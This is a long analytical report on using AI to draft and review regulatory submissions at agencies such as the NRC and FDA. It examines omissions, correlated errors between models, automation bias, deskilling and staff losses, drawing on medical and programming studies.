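Medicine has better error counts than nuclear power because researchers can compare an AI-written note with the patient's records or a transcript of the consultation. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared records written by doctors and by two AI models for patients with acute poisoning. The doctors left out an average of 0.68 items per record, compared with 1.45 for GPT-5.1 and 1.62 for DeepSeek-V3.2. All three included invented information at about the same rate, roughly once in every four records.

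However, omissions are hard to count because a good summary leaves things out on purpose. Three audits of AI-written clinical notes put omissions at 54% to 86% of all errors. *One note in three* (2026), a stricter audit of three commercial products, found a much lower share because it confirmed only 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. In a test of emergency department notes, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions in 50 AI drafts, but doctors who wrote the same notes themselves left out the same items 58% of the time, so these omissions may not have mattered much.

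AI can also leave out less than people do. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* found that, after doctors had edited both, summaries drafted by AI were more complete than those drafted by doctors. But the AI-drafted summaries contained slightly more false statements, which the doctors had not removed.

There is stronger evidence that AI reviewers miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers gave a flawed copy of a clinical note a lower score than the sound original, using 500 such pairs. The eight versions of the reviewer did so 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was something added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something was missing. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers attribute the difference to omissions leaving the model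 no text to examine. Listing the facts in the transcript before looking for each one in the note helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions.

It is less clear that people also have trouble spotting omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. But *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites simulation studies to suggest that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to spot. If people are better than AI at finding omissions, an agency that uses AI to screen submissions should still have its experts look for what is missing.

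### When the checker makes the same mistakes

An applicant may draft a submission with one AI model while the regulator reads it with a similar one. For instance, both reactor tests used Microsoft's cloud and NRC staff use Microsoft's Copilot, although this does not show the underlying models would be the same. Similar models tend to make mistakes on the same items, and these correlated errors make a second check less useful than it seems.

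Suppose an application contains 40 errors. A checker that catches 90% of errors, whatever their type, leaves 4. If the checker instead resembles the model that wrote the application and cannot detect half of the errors, it misses those 20 and catches 90% of the other 20, leaving 22. Improving it to catch 99% of the errors it can detect would still leave about 20. A checker that catches only 60% of errors, but shares no blind spot with the model that wrote the application, would leave 16.

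The regulator is worse off if the applicant has already run such a check. The application then arrives with 22 errors, 20 of them in the shared blind spot. The regulator's similar model will find about 2, which would make the application look nearly free of errors. This could happen in practice, since the Department of Energy plans an AI "reviewing agent" to check drafts against NRC guidance before submission.

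The blind spot of one half is an assumption, but several recent studies have measured how often models err alike:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models were more alike in their errors, even when they came from different companies.
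- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%.
- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven developers carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.
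- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%.

Faulty questions may explain part of these results, because when the answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly are all marked wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises this possibility for the confident errors it found that GPT and Claude models share. Kohli's answer key came from majority votes among 100 people, on questions where people often disagree.

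Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, come closest to measuring the blind spot in the example. They had pairs of models judge whether the same statements were true. If the first model wrongly accepts a share p₁ of the false statements and the second a share p₂, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Take models that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false statements. If their errors are independent, ρ is zero and both accept 0.5%. If ρ is 0.3, close to the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured, both accept about 2.5%, or five times as many.

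Across 15 openly available models, the second model in a pair disagreed with only 39% to 43% of the better model's errors, depending on the method. These percentages come from classifiers that read the models' internal activity and were more accurate than the models' own answers. At that rate, the second model would miss 23 or 24 of the 40 errors in the example, so the blind spot assumed there is not extreme. Pairing models from different families barely helped. Both models accepted 8.9% of false statements in pairs from different families, compared with 9.8% or 8.4% in pairs from the same family. A regulator therefore can't assume that switching to another supplier's model makes its check independent.

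*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) gives a more hopeful result. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and the others caught 22 of the 29 it missed, for a total of 93. One reason may be that systems reviewing a whole paper can choose different things to comment on, whereas systems answering a multiple-choice question have the same few answers to choose from.

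Pooling the systems' comments would give agency staff a lot to read, though. The 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard made about 3,600 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

None of these studies used regulatory submissions. Many tested models on questions that had to be answered from memory or by reasoning, whereas a model checking a leak limit can look it up in the design documents. Shared errors are therefore probably a smaller problem for copied values than for omissions and framing, where the model has to judge what belongs in the document.

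### Are these only first drafts?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, opposes using AI to write nuclear licensing documents. In its November 2025 report, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the documents are meant to help the people responsible for a reactor understand and control its risks, and that these people gain much of their understanding by working through the analysis. On this view, even a flawless AI draft would do some harm, because the engineers would have skipped the reasoning that the document is supposed to record.

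Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that review would make the drafts safe. AI text can be convincing and look compliant while containing subtle errors and omissions, and people tend to trust it. Guerra and Khlaaf expect proper checking to take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite a 2025 NASA report that found no substantiated evidence that language models can properly write the arguments in a safety case, and an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower.

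The Department of Energy replies that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". It wants AI to write first drafts so that specialists can spend their time refining and reviewing them. In both tests, the tools worked mainly from documents engineers had already written, so much of the reasoning was done before the AI started. There is also evidence that review can work. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

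The accuracy argument against AI drafts has weakened. Guerra and Khlaaf relied on results from 2025 and earlier, including poor scores for GPT-4o. That model got the leak limit wrong in Idaho, but two newer models got it right. The Idaho analysts expected to save time even with GPT-4o, which contradicts the prediction that review would take longer, although nobody has timed a review thorough enough to find the omissions.

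The argument about understanding applies however accurate the models are, but its importance depends on the task. It matters little if AI only moves the engineers' own analysis from one template to another, which is roughly what Gordian did with a preliminary analysis. It matters much more if AI selects which accidents to consider or writes the argument that the safeguards are sufficient, because the engineers may then approve reasoning that they could not have produced or defended. A regulator can test for this by asking the applicant's engineers to explain the analysis in person, without the document.

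## Do people who rely on AI become worse at checking?

A reviewer who relies on AI may pay less attention while the tool is running. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, over other evidence. The reviewer may also lose a skill over time through lack of practice, and someone new to the job may never learn it. Both are called deskilling. Attention may recover once the tool is off, but a skill that was never learned has to be taught. Most of the experiments come from medicine and programming.

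### Attention while the tool is on

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where people followed wrong advice from automated systems and also overlooked problems that the systems failed to flag. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a well-known experiment with 27 radiologists. The suggestions they saw for the first ten mammograms were all right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. No hospital would use a tool with that many errors, so the experiment shows that experts are susceptible but doesn't measure how often AI misleads them at work.

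*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects people from AI errors. The 44 doctors in the trial had all received 20 hours of training in using and evaluating language models. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That gap is averaged over all six cases, so if the planted errors did no harm in the other three, the loss in the affected cases was about 28 points.

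All the doctors in this trial had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that included a baseline. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

An AI's failure to flag a problem can also mislead people. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% alone and only 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Still, it is probably the most relevant of these results for a regulator, because omissions are the errors AI reviewers are worst at finding. If an agency uses AI to flag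 problems in a submission, its staff may look less carefully at everything the AI did not flag.

People also defer to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Reviewers who trust a colleague's summary already run this risk. AI increases it mainly by producing far more summaries and by giving everybody the same one.

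### Skills that experts may lose

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. The centres switched the tool on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had practised for nearly 28 years on average.

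These doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Something other than AI might still explain the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not rule out an effect of the extra work or of other differences between patients.

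The examinations with AI give an even stronger reason for doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those, which is also below their old rate without AI. In trials, these tools usually raise detection. Either the doctors had lost so much skill in three months that the tool could not make up for it, or something else was lowering detection at the time. The second explanation seems more likely, at least for part of the fall. The decline was also 15 points among the five female doctors but only 3 points among the 14 male doctors, and nobody has explained the difference. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may mostly have missed less dangerous growths.

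A Norwegian trial with a better design found no lasting change. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

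| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss, such as a true fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the tool, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose anything.

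Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect in Poland may therefore have been a temporary lapse in attention that carried over to days without the tool, rather than a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after they began using such a tool, although their growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

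Sánchez's review, whose last literature search was in August 2026, found only the Polish study on this question and missed the Norwegian trial, published in June. Together, the two studies make a fairly weak case that AI erodes experts' skills. None of these studies followed doctors who had gone for years without practising the skill, which is the situation an agency should worry about most.

### Skills that newcomers never learn

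Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment at the AI company Anthropic with 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required the library. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average on a 27-point quiz, a gap reported as 17%. They were not significantly faster, although all of them finished both tasks, while four people in the other group did not. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how.

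Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
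| Started with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The people who used AI as a checker learned least and took longest. This is only weak evidence, because the group had four people and participants chose their own way of working, so weaker programmers may have asked for more help. The experiment also measured learning only within about an hour, among people whom the researchers had told to work as fast as they could.

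Other experiments have found conflicting overall effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of this research, describes trials totaling 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's work but left them worse at doing it alone. The harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. But in a supervised experiment with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

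Fan explains the results by arguing that effort is part of learning. People remember more when they have to recall facts, notice their own mistakes and correct them, even though this makes the work slower and less pleasant. An assistant that takes over those parts of a task removes some of the practice. The explanation fits the results well, but Fan points out that no trial has randomly assigned how much of the thinking people do themselves.

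The best evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice looked more reliant on AI improved more slowly, except among users who had competed in elite contests. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with an AI detection tool later did better colonoscopies on their own than those who trained without it. The study had only six doctors, but its result is plausible, because a tool that marks a polyp also shows a beginner what polyps look like. An AI assistant that writes a finished assessment, however, gives a new reviewer much less practice in making one.

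### Better results with weaker skills

AI can improve professional work. The strongest evidence is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method of two readers. Sánchez reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers.

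This does not conflict with the experiments on wrong advice. Suppose that a submission contains 100 errors and a reviewer working alone would find 70 of them. An AI tool finds 80, and the reviewer searches for the other 20. At the old rate of 70%, the reviewer would find 14 of these, for a total of 94. If relying on the tool cuts that rate to 40%, the reviewer finds only 8, for a total of 88. That is still better than 70, so the agency's managers have no reason to suspect that the reviewer has become much worse at finding what the AI misses.

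The benefit disappears if the applicant has already fixed the 80 errors with a similar tool, as in the earlier example of shared blind spots. A reviewer who relies on the agency's tool then finds 8 of the remaining 20, whereas one working without it would have found 14. In this case the agency would do better to switch the tool off, at least for a first reading.

The kind of task also matters. In a randomised trial of 50 doctors working on difficult written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests this may be because checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas in screening the doctor can easily look at a spot the AI has marked. The trial did not test this explanation. If it is right, reviewers will find it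 harder to make good use of an AI's opinion on whether a drug trial is trustworthy than of a flag on two tables that disagree.

### What seems to help

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer is one of the best-supported remedies for automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI software auditors, cites human experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. A drug reviewer could write down the main weaknesses of a trial before opening the AI summary. This uses some of the time the summary was meant to save, but the reviewer can still benefit from the AI afterwards. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again, and their accuracy rose. The exercise did not test whether their first answers protected them from bad advice.

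Asking the AI to explain itself is less reliable. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task, and can increase it otherwise. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or the explanation contradicted itself. This supports the FDA's requirement that Elsa provide citations, although a reviewer still has to open them.

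Asking people to justify their AI-assisted decisions in writing is sensible, but there is little evidence that it works. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that people who make important decisions with AI explain them in their own words, but they ran no experiment. The practice would also fail if reviewers let the AI write the explanation.

There is little evidence that practising without AI prevents a loss of skill. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, so if AI caused their decline, that much practice did not prevent it. Regular tests of how well doctors work alone would at least reveal a decline that practice had failed to prevent. Sánchez proposes such tests but says the idea still needs a trial.

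For newcomers, changing what the AI provides looks more promising. Fan describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students in which a standard GPT-4 tutor improved results on practice problems by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%, compared with students who had no AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice results by 127% and did no detectable harm to exam scores. *AI Cosmos* (2026) likewise found that people learned more from a system built for teaching than from an ordinary assistant.

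Reminders to reflect may not be enough on their own. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback about people's own thinking made them hand less of it to an AI assistant. But in another trial in Fan's review, with 329 students, those who received only reflective questions often failed to act on them, while those who also received specific instructions revised their work most often. A new reviewer probably needs both a prompt to think again and an experienced colleague to say what is wrong with a draft.

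### From doctors to regulators

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI makes regulators or auditors worse at checking. Athni lists "regulatory deskilling" among the risks of Elsa 4.0, because reviewers may have less direct contact with the original evidence, but gives no measurements. Any conclusion about agencies therefore depends on how closely their work resembles that of the doctors and programmers in these studies.

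Regulators have some advantages over a doctor who has seconds to notice a polyp. A drug review takes months, and reviewers can return to the data, ask the company questions and recompute a result. A physician and a statistician examine the same trial from different angles, and both know that the company wants approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. A reviewer who has to defend a decision may therefore be more careful than a volunteer in an experiment.

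However, extra time helps only if reviewers spend it on checking. The doctors in Pakistan had about 12 minutes per case, could use other references and were free to ignore the AI, but wrong advice still misled them. Checking is also harder in a regulatory review. A doctor can quickly look again at a marked spot, but a reviewer may have to search thousands of pages to learn whether a summary left out an important study. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. A team of reviewers also offers less protection than it seems to if all its members start from the same summary.

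Regulators also get slower feedback than doctors. A laboratory can soon tell a doctor whether a growth was an adenoma, and clinics can calculate detection rates every few months. A drug reviewer may wait years to learn that an approval was a mistake, and may never learn that a rejection was one. If reviewers' skills declined as much as the Polish study suggests doctors' skills did, an agency could easily fail to notice.

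Automation bias is the effect most likely to carry over to regulators, especially when the AI fails to mention a problem. The evidence that experienced reviewers would lose their skills is much weaker. New reviewers are a greater concern, because they learn to judge evidence by working through submissions, much as the programmers learned the library by using it. An agency could have them write their first reviews themselves, using AI only for explanations. They would also need experienced reviewers to correct their work, which is possible only if the agency has kept enough of them.

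## How can a whole agency lose the capacity to check?

An agency can lose its capacity to check claims even if none of its current reviewers gets worse at the job. To keep that capacity, it has to replace reviewers who retire, train the new ones, maintain its software, and fund all of this. AI could weaken each of these efforts without anyone deciding that the agency should check less.

### How faster reviews could weaken an agency

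Suppose a medicines agency takes ten months for each review, and AI cuts that to six. At first this is a clear gain, because the reviewers still know how to do the work themselves and can spend the four months saved recomputing results and visiting trial sites.

An agency starts to lose the capacity to check if legislators and managers adjust deadlines and budgets to the speed of AI-assisted reviews. Once reviews must be finished in six months, a reviewer who doubts an AI summary no longer has time to redo the work behind it. Restoring the old deadlines is difficult because the agency would have to ask for more money to do the same number of reviews.

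New reviewers used to learn by doing the slow parts of a review, such as tracing figures to their sources and writing the first draft. If AI does these in minutes, a manager with a six-month deadline has little reason to give them to a beginner. Beginners still finish their cases, but fewer of them learn to review a drug on their own.

An agency can also lose the ability to use its own tools. A reactor simulation code is useful only if someone can set it up for a new design and recognise a nonsensical result. If staff stop running it regularly, that knowledge is lost when the last person who has it leaves. Reviewers who no longer recompute results may also stop asking companies for data in a form that makes recomputing possible.

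Eventually nobody can say what an unaided review would have found. In the first year of using AI, the agency could easily have two teams review the same drug, one with AI and one without. Ten years later it may not have enough people who can do the review without AI, so it can't tell how much of its ability to check has been lost.

### A simple model of the reviewers

A small calculation shows how slowly this could happen. Assume that an agency has 100 reviewers who can do a full review without AI. Each year 10% of them leave and 10 newcomers qualify, so the number stays at 100. Now suppose that only 5 newcomers a year learn to work unaided. After t years, the number of qualified reviewers is

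50 + 50 × 0.9ᵗ

The table compares this with two other cases: a milder fall, to 8 newcomers a year, and a sudden cut of 15 reviewers, after which 10 newcomers still qualify each year.

| Years later | 5 qualify each year | 8 qualify each year | 15 leave at once, 10 qualify each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| 5 | 80 | 92 | 91 |
| 10 | 67 | 87 | 95 |
| 20 | 56 | 82 | 98 |
| In the end | 50 | 80 | 100 |

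A sudden cut in reviewers does the most damage at first, but the agency recovers if it keeps training people. A fall in the number who qualify does lasting damage and is easier to miss. After ten years the agency might still employ 100 reviewers, and its staffing tables would not show that a third of them needed AI to do the work.

The model includes the assumption that AI will halve the number who qualify, but the experiments on newcomers described earlier are too short to support any particular number. The model also treats all reviewers alike. In practice the most experienced people, who train newcomers, often leave first, so a real agency might recover from a sudden cut more slowly than the table shows.

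### Depending on a supplier

An agency that relies on AI also relies on the company that provides it. When the FDA moved Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, the tool kept its name, but a different model can make different mistakes. A reviewer who had learned where the old model was unreliable would have to learn this again for the new one. The FDA would also have to repeat any accuracy tests it had run.

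The switch shows that the FDA was not tied to one model. However, Athni reports that the agency built Elsa on Google's cloud, so Google now supplies both the model and the computing service it runs on. The FDA would probably find it harder to change both than to change the model alone.

Doing without such a tool would be even harder now that reviewers can search the agency's data through Elsa. If the supplier withdrew a model or had a long outage, reviewers could carry on only if older search methods still worked and enough people remembered how to use them.

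### More to read

AI also makes it easier to send material to regulators. According to *The “Inequality of Arms” Problem* (Etherington, 2026), a number of regulators report a marked increase in long, sophisticated submissions written with language models. Some misquote legislation or cite invented authorities, and checking them takes time. Regulators are still legally required to consider each submission fairly.

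Etherington, a lawyer, mainly describes complaints and disciplinary cases and does not give counts. Drug and reactor applications are different kinds of documents, but AI makes them faster to write too. A reviewer who can thoroughly check 20 pages a day would need more than ten working days to check the 208 pages that Everstar's tool wrote in one day.

An agency that falls behind will be tempted to use AI to review AI-written documents, which brings in the shared blind spots described earlier. Etherington suggests simpler measures, including page limits, templates and a firm focus on the issues that affect the decision. These should help with padded complaints, but less with a reactor application, where a regulator may need the detail.

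### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a good test case for the mechanism because it has lost many staff, faces tight deadlines and publishes detailed figures. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026. Most of the losses were voluntary retirements.

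The NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026) reports that 510 permanent employees left and 59 joined between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. The agency had 2,885 staff at the start of that period, including temporary employees, according to its *August Senate EPW Request*. Nearly 18% therefore left in 16 months, about twice the usual rate of 7% a year. Jennifer Golder, the agency's head of personnel, said that the departure of so many senior leaders had created a "knowledge vacuum".

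Meanwhile, the deadlines became shorter. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to set fixed limits of no more than 12 or 18 months for its decisions. The NRC changed its review schedules to match, but it has not yet written fixed deadlines for final decisions into its rules.

The deadline was not based on any speed that AI had already achieved. For example, a slide from Dave's May 2026 talk compares the review of NuScale's reactor around 2020, which took seven years and $500 million, with the 18 months in the president's order and a suggested cost of $10 million. Between them is the question "How?", and Dave offers AI as part of the answer.

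Budgets also reflect the expected gains in speed. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* (2026) reports that the White House's proposal for 2027 would cut the NRC by 196 full-time posts, or 7%. In the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to Examine NRC's Proposed FY 2027 Budget* (2026), one senator welcomed the prospect of the agency completing a growing licensing workload "faster and with fewer staff". From October 2026, the NRC also caps the fees it charges applicants for reviews, according to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). Once a review reaches its cap, the NRC can't bill the applicant for further checking.

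This looks like the early part of the mechanism, but AI did not start it. In exit surveys, departing staff mostly cited limits on remote work, stress and pay. About 112 of the 510 left under a government-wide resignation programme, and a hiring freeze kept the agency from replacing many of the others.

The NRC also had staffing problems long before it had language models. GAO's *Human Capital* (2007) warned that retirements and an expected wave of reactor applications would strain the workforce. The agency grew from 3,100 employees in 2005 to nearly 4,000 in 2011, according to Government Executive (2017). By January 2022, before ChatGPT was released, it had shrunk by about a third, to 2,686.

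Politics may also weaken checking. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) cites three serving officials who said that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Department of Energy. If they are right, the agency could have excellent reviewers and still fail to act on its reviewers' findings.

The later part of the mechanism, in which newcomers stop learning the work, is less evident. The NRC trains graduates through an 18-month apprenticeship, with three months of basic training and three five-month placements in the agency's offices. Between 23 and 25 people completed the program in each of the first three groups, which started two years apart. The NRC planned to take 30 apprentices in July 2026 and a new group every year after that, so it is trying to train more people.

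Thirty is still a small number for an agency of about 2,450 people, which would lose around 170 a year at its usual rate. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that "interns and fellows" would replace the most experienced staff. In their placements, the apprentices would learn far more from five months of writing safety evaluations under an expert than from five months of tidying up AI drafts.

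### The FDA

The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, traces the shortage to the previous year's mass departures, including layoffs and early retirements. The mass layoffs of April 2025 came before the FDA launched Elsa, so the tool did not create the shortage. At most, managers may have hoped that Elsa would help make up for the lost staff.

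Athni warns that sudden staff cuts could leave the agency with too few people to check Elsa's output reliably. A reviewer covering for two missing colleagues has more reason to accept a summary without reading it, even if those colleagues left for reasons unrelated to AI.

The FDA's experience also shows that pressure for speed can ease and that faster reviews do not inevitably become permanent deadlines. Makary launched a pilot programme offering very fast reviews for selected drugs. Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency had quietly shelved it by November 2026.

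### What AI itself may have caused

The evidence suggests that cuts, retirements and political decisions caused the staff losses at both agencies, but AI could make those losses last longer. If a short-staffed office uses AI to meet its deadlines, its managers will find it harder to argue for filling the empty posts.

If that were happening, hiring should stay low after the freezes end, but so far it has not. The NRC hired only 17 people between October 2025 and March 2026, while 289 left. From April to June 2026 it hired 55 and lost 68. The FDA's vacancies suggest that it wants more people too. The proposed cut of 196 posts at the NRC suggests the opposite, although it may owe more to the administration's wider effort to shrink the government than to AI.

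### On time with fewer people

Supporters of the changes at the NRC read the same events very differently. In their view, the agency was slow because of its procedures, and it can do the same work with fewer people. In Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026), government and industry experts say that efforts to speed up nuclear development are starting to pay off. The NRC has published figures that support them:

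| Review | Planned months | Actual months | Resources saved against estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1 | 21 | 18 | 6% |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | 14 | 10 | 43% |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 | 21 | 13% |
| Columbia-class propulsion plant | 14 | 10 | 29% |
| NuScale US460 | 24 | 22 | 8% |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 | 27 | 18 | 11% |

All six reviews finished early and under their estimates, but AI was probably not the main reason. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits savings of up to eight months on construction permits to better management, reviewing several parts of an application at once, and the way staff worked with the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety. If these changes only removed waiting and duplication, the NRC may have checked the applications as thoroughly as before.

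The figures can't show whether it did. Suppose an application contains 40 errors. One team finds 36 in ten months, and another finds 20 in the same time. The table would list both reviews as ten months long. The second team might even look more efficient, because it would have fewer problems to discuss with the applicant.

The savings also depend on the estimates. The Hermes 2 review came in 43% under its estimate, but the reactor followed a similar one from the same company, so staff could presumably reuse much of their earlier work. That is a good reason for a fast review, but it would not apply to an unfamiliar design.

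Feedback is as slow here as it is for drugs. Some mistakes will become apparent during construction or in the later review for an operating licence, but others would matter only in an accident that may never happen. A clean record over the next few years would therefore be weak evidence that the reviews were sound.

Licensing times also don't measure the rest of the agency's work. The NRC did not complete some of its 2025 inspections of operating reactors because of the government shutdown that autumn. An agency under pressure could meet every licensing deadline by moving people away from inspections, and the table above would look the same.

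Counting the people who can still do each kind of review without AI would be more informative. Two years ago the NRC could not have started such a count, because it had no central record of who had completed which technical qualification. It has since gathered the records of more than 80 qualification programmes. These show who once passed, but the agency would still have to test whether those people can do the work today.

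## What happened when aviation and banking regulators relied on industry's own analyses?

Regulators relied on firms' own analyses long before language models could draft them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees approve much of the evidence that a new design is safe, and banking supervisors let large banks calculate how much capital they need. Detailed official inquiries into both arrangements show how much a regulator can miss when the regulated party does most of the analysis and decides how to describe it. Neither arrangement involved generative AI, so the inquiries can't show what difference AI-written analysis makes.

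### How manufacturers do part of the FAA's work

US law allows the FAA to delegate testing, inspection and certification to qualified private parties. The FAA created its current programme for companies, Organization Designation Authorization, in 2005, according to *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG). A manufacturer in the programme sets up a unit of its own employees to judge, on the FAA's behalf, whether parts of a design meet the safety rules. The company must not pressure them. By 2015 about 80 organisations had such authority, and a joint government and industry group had urged the FAA to use the programme more (DOT OIG, 2015).

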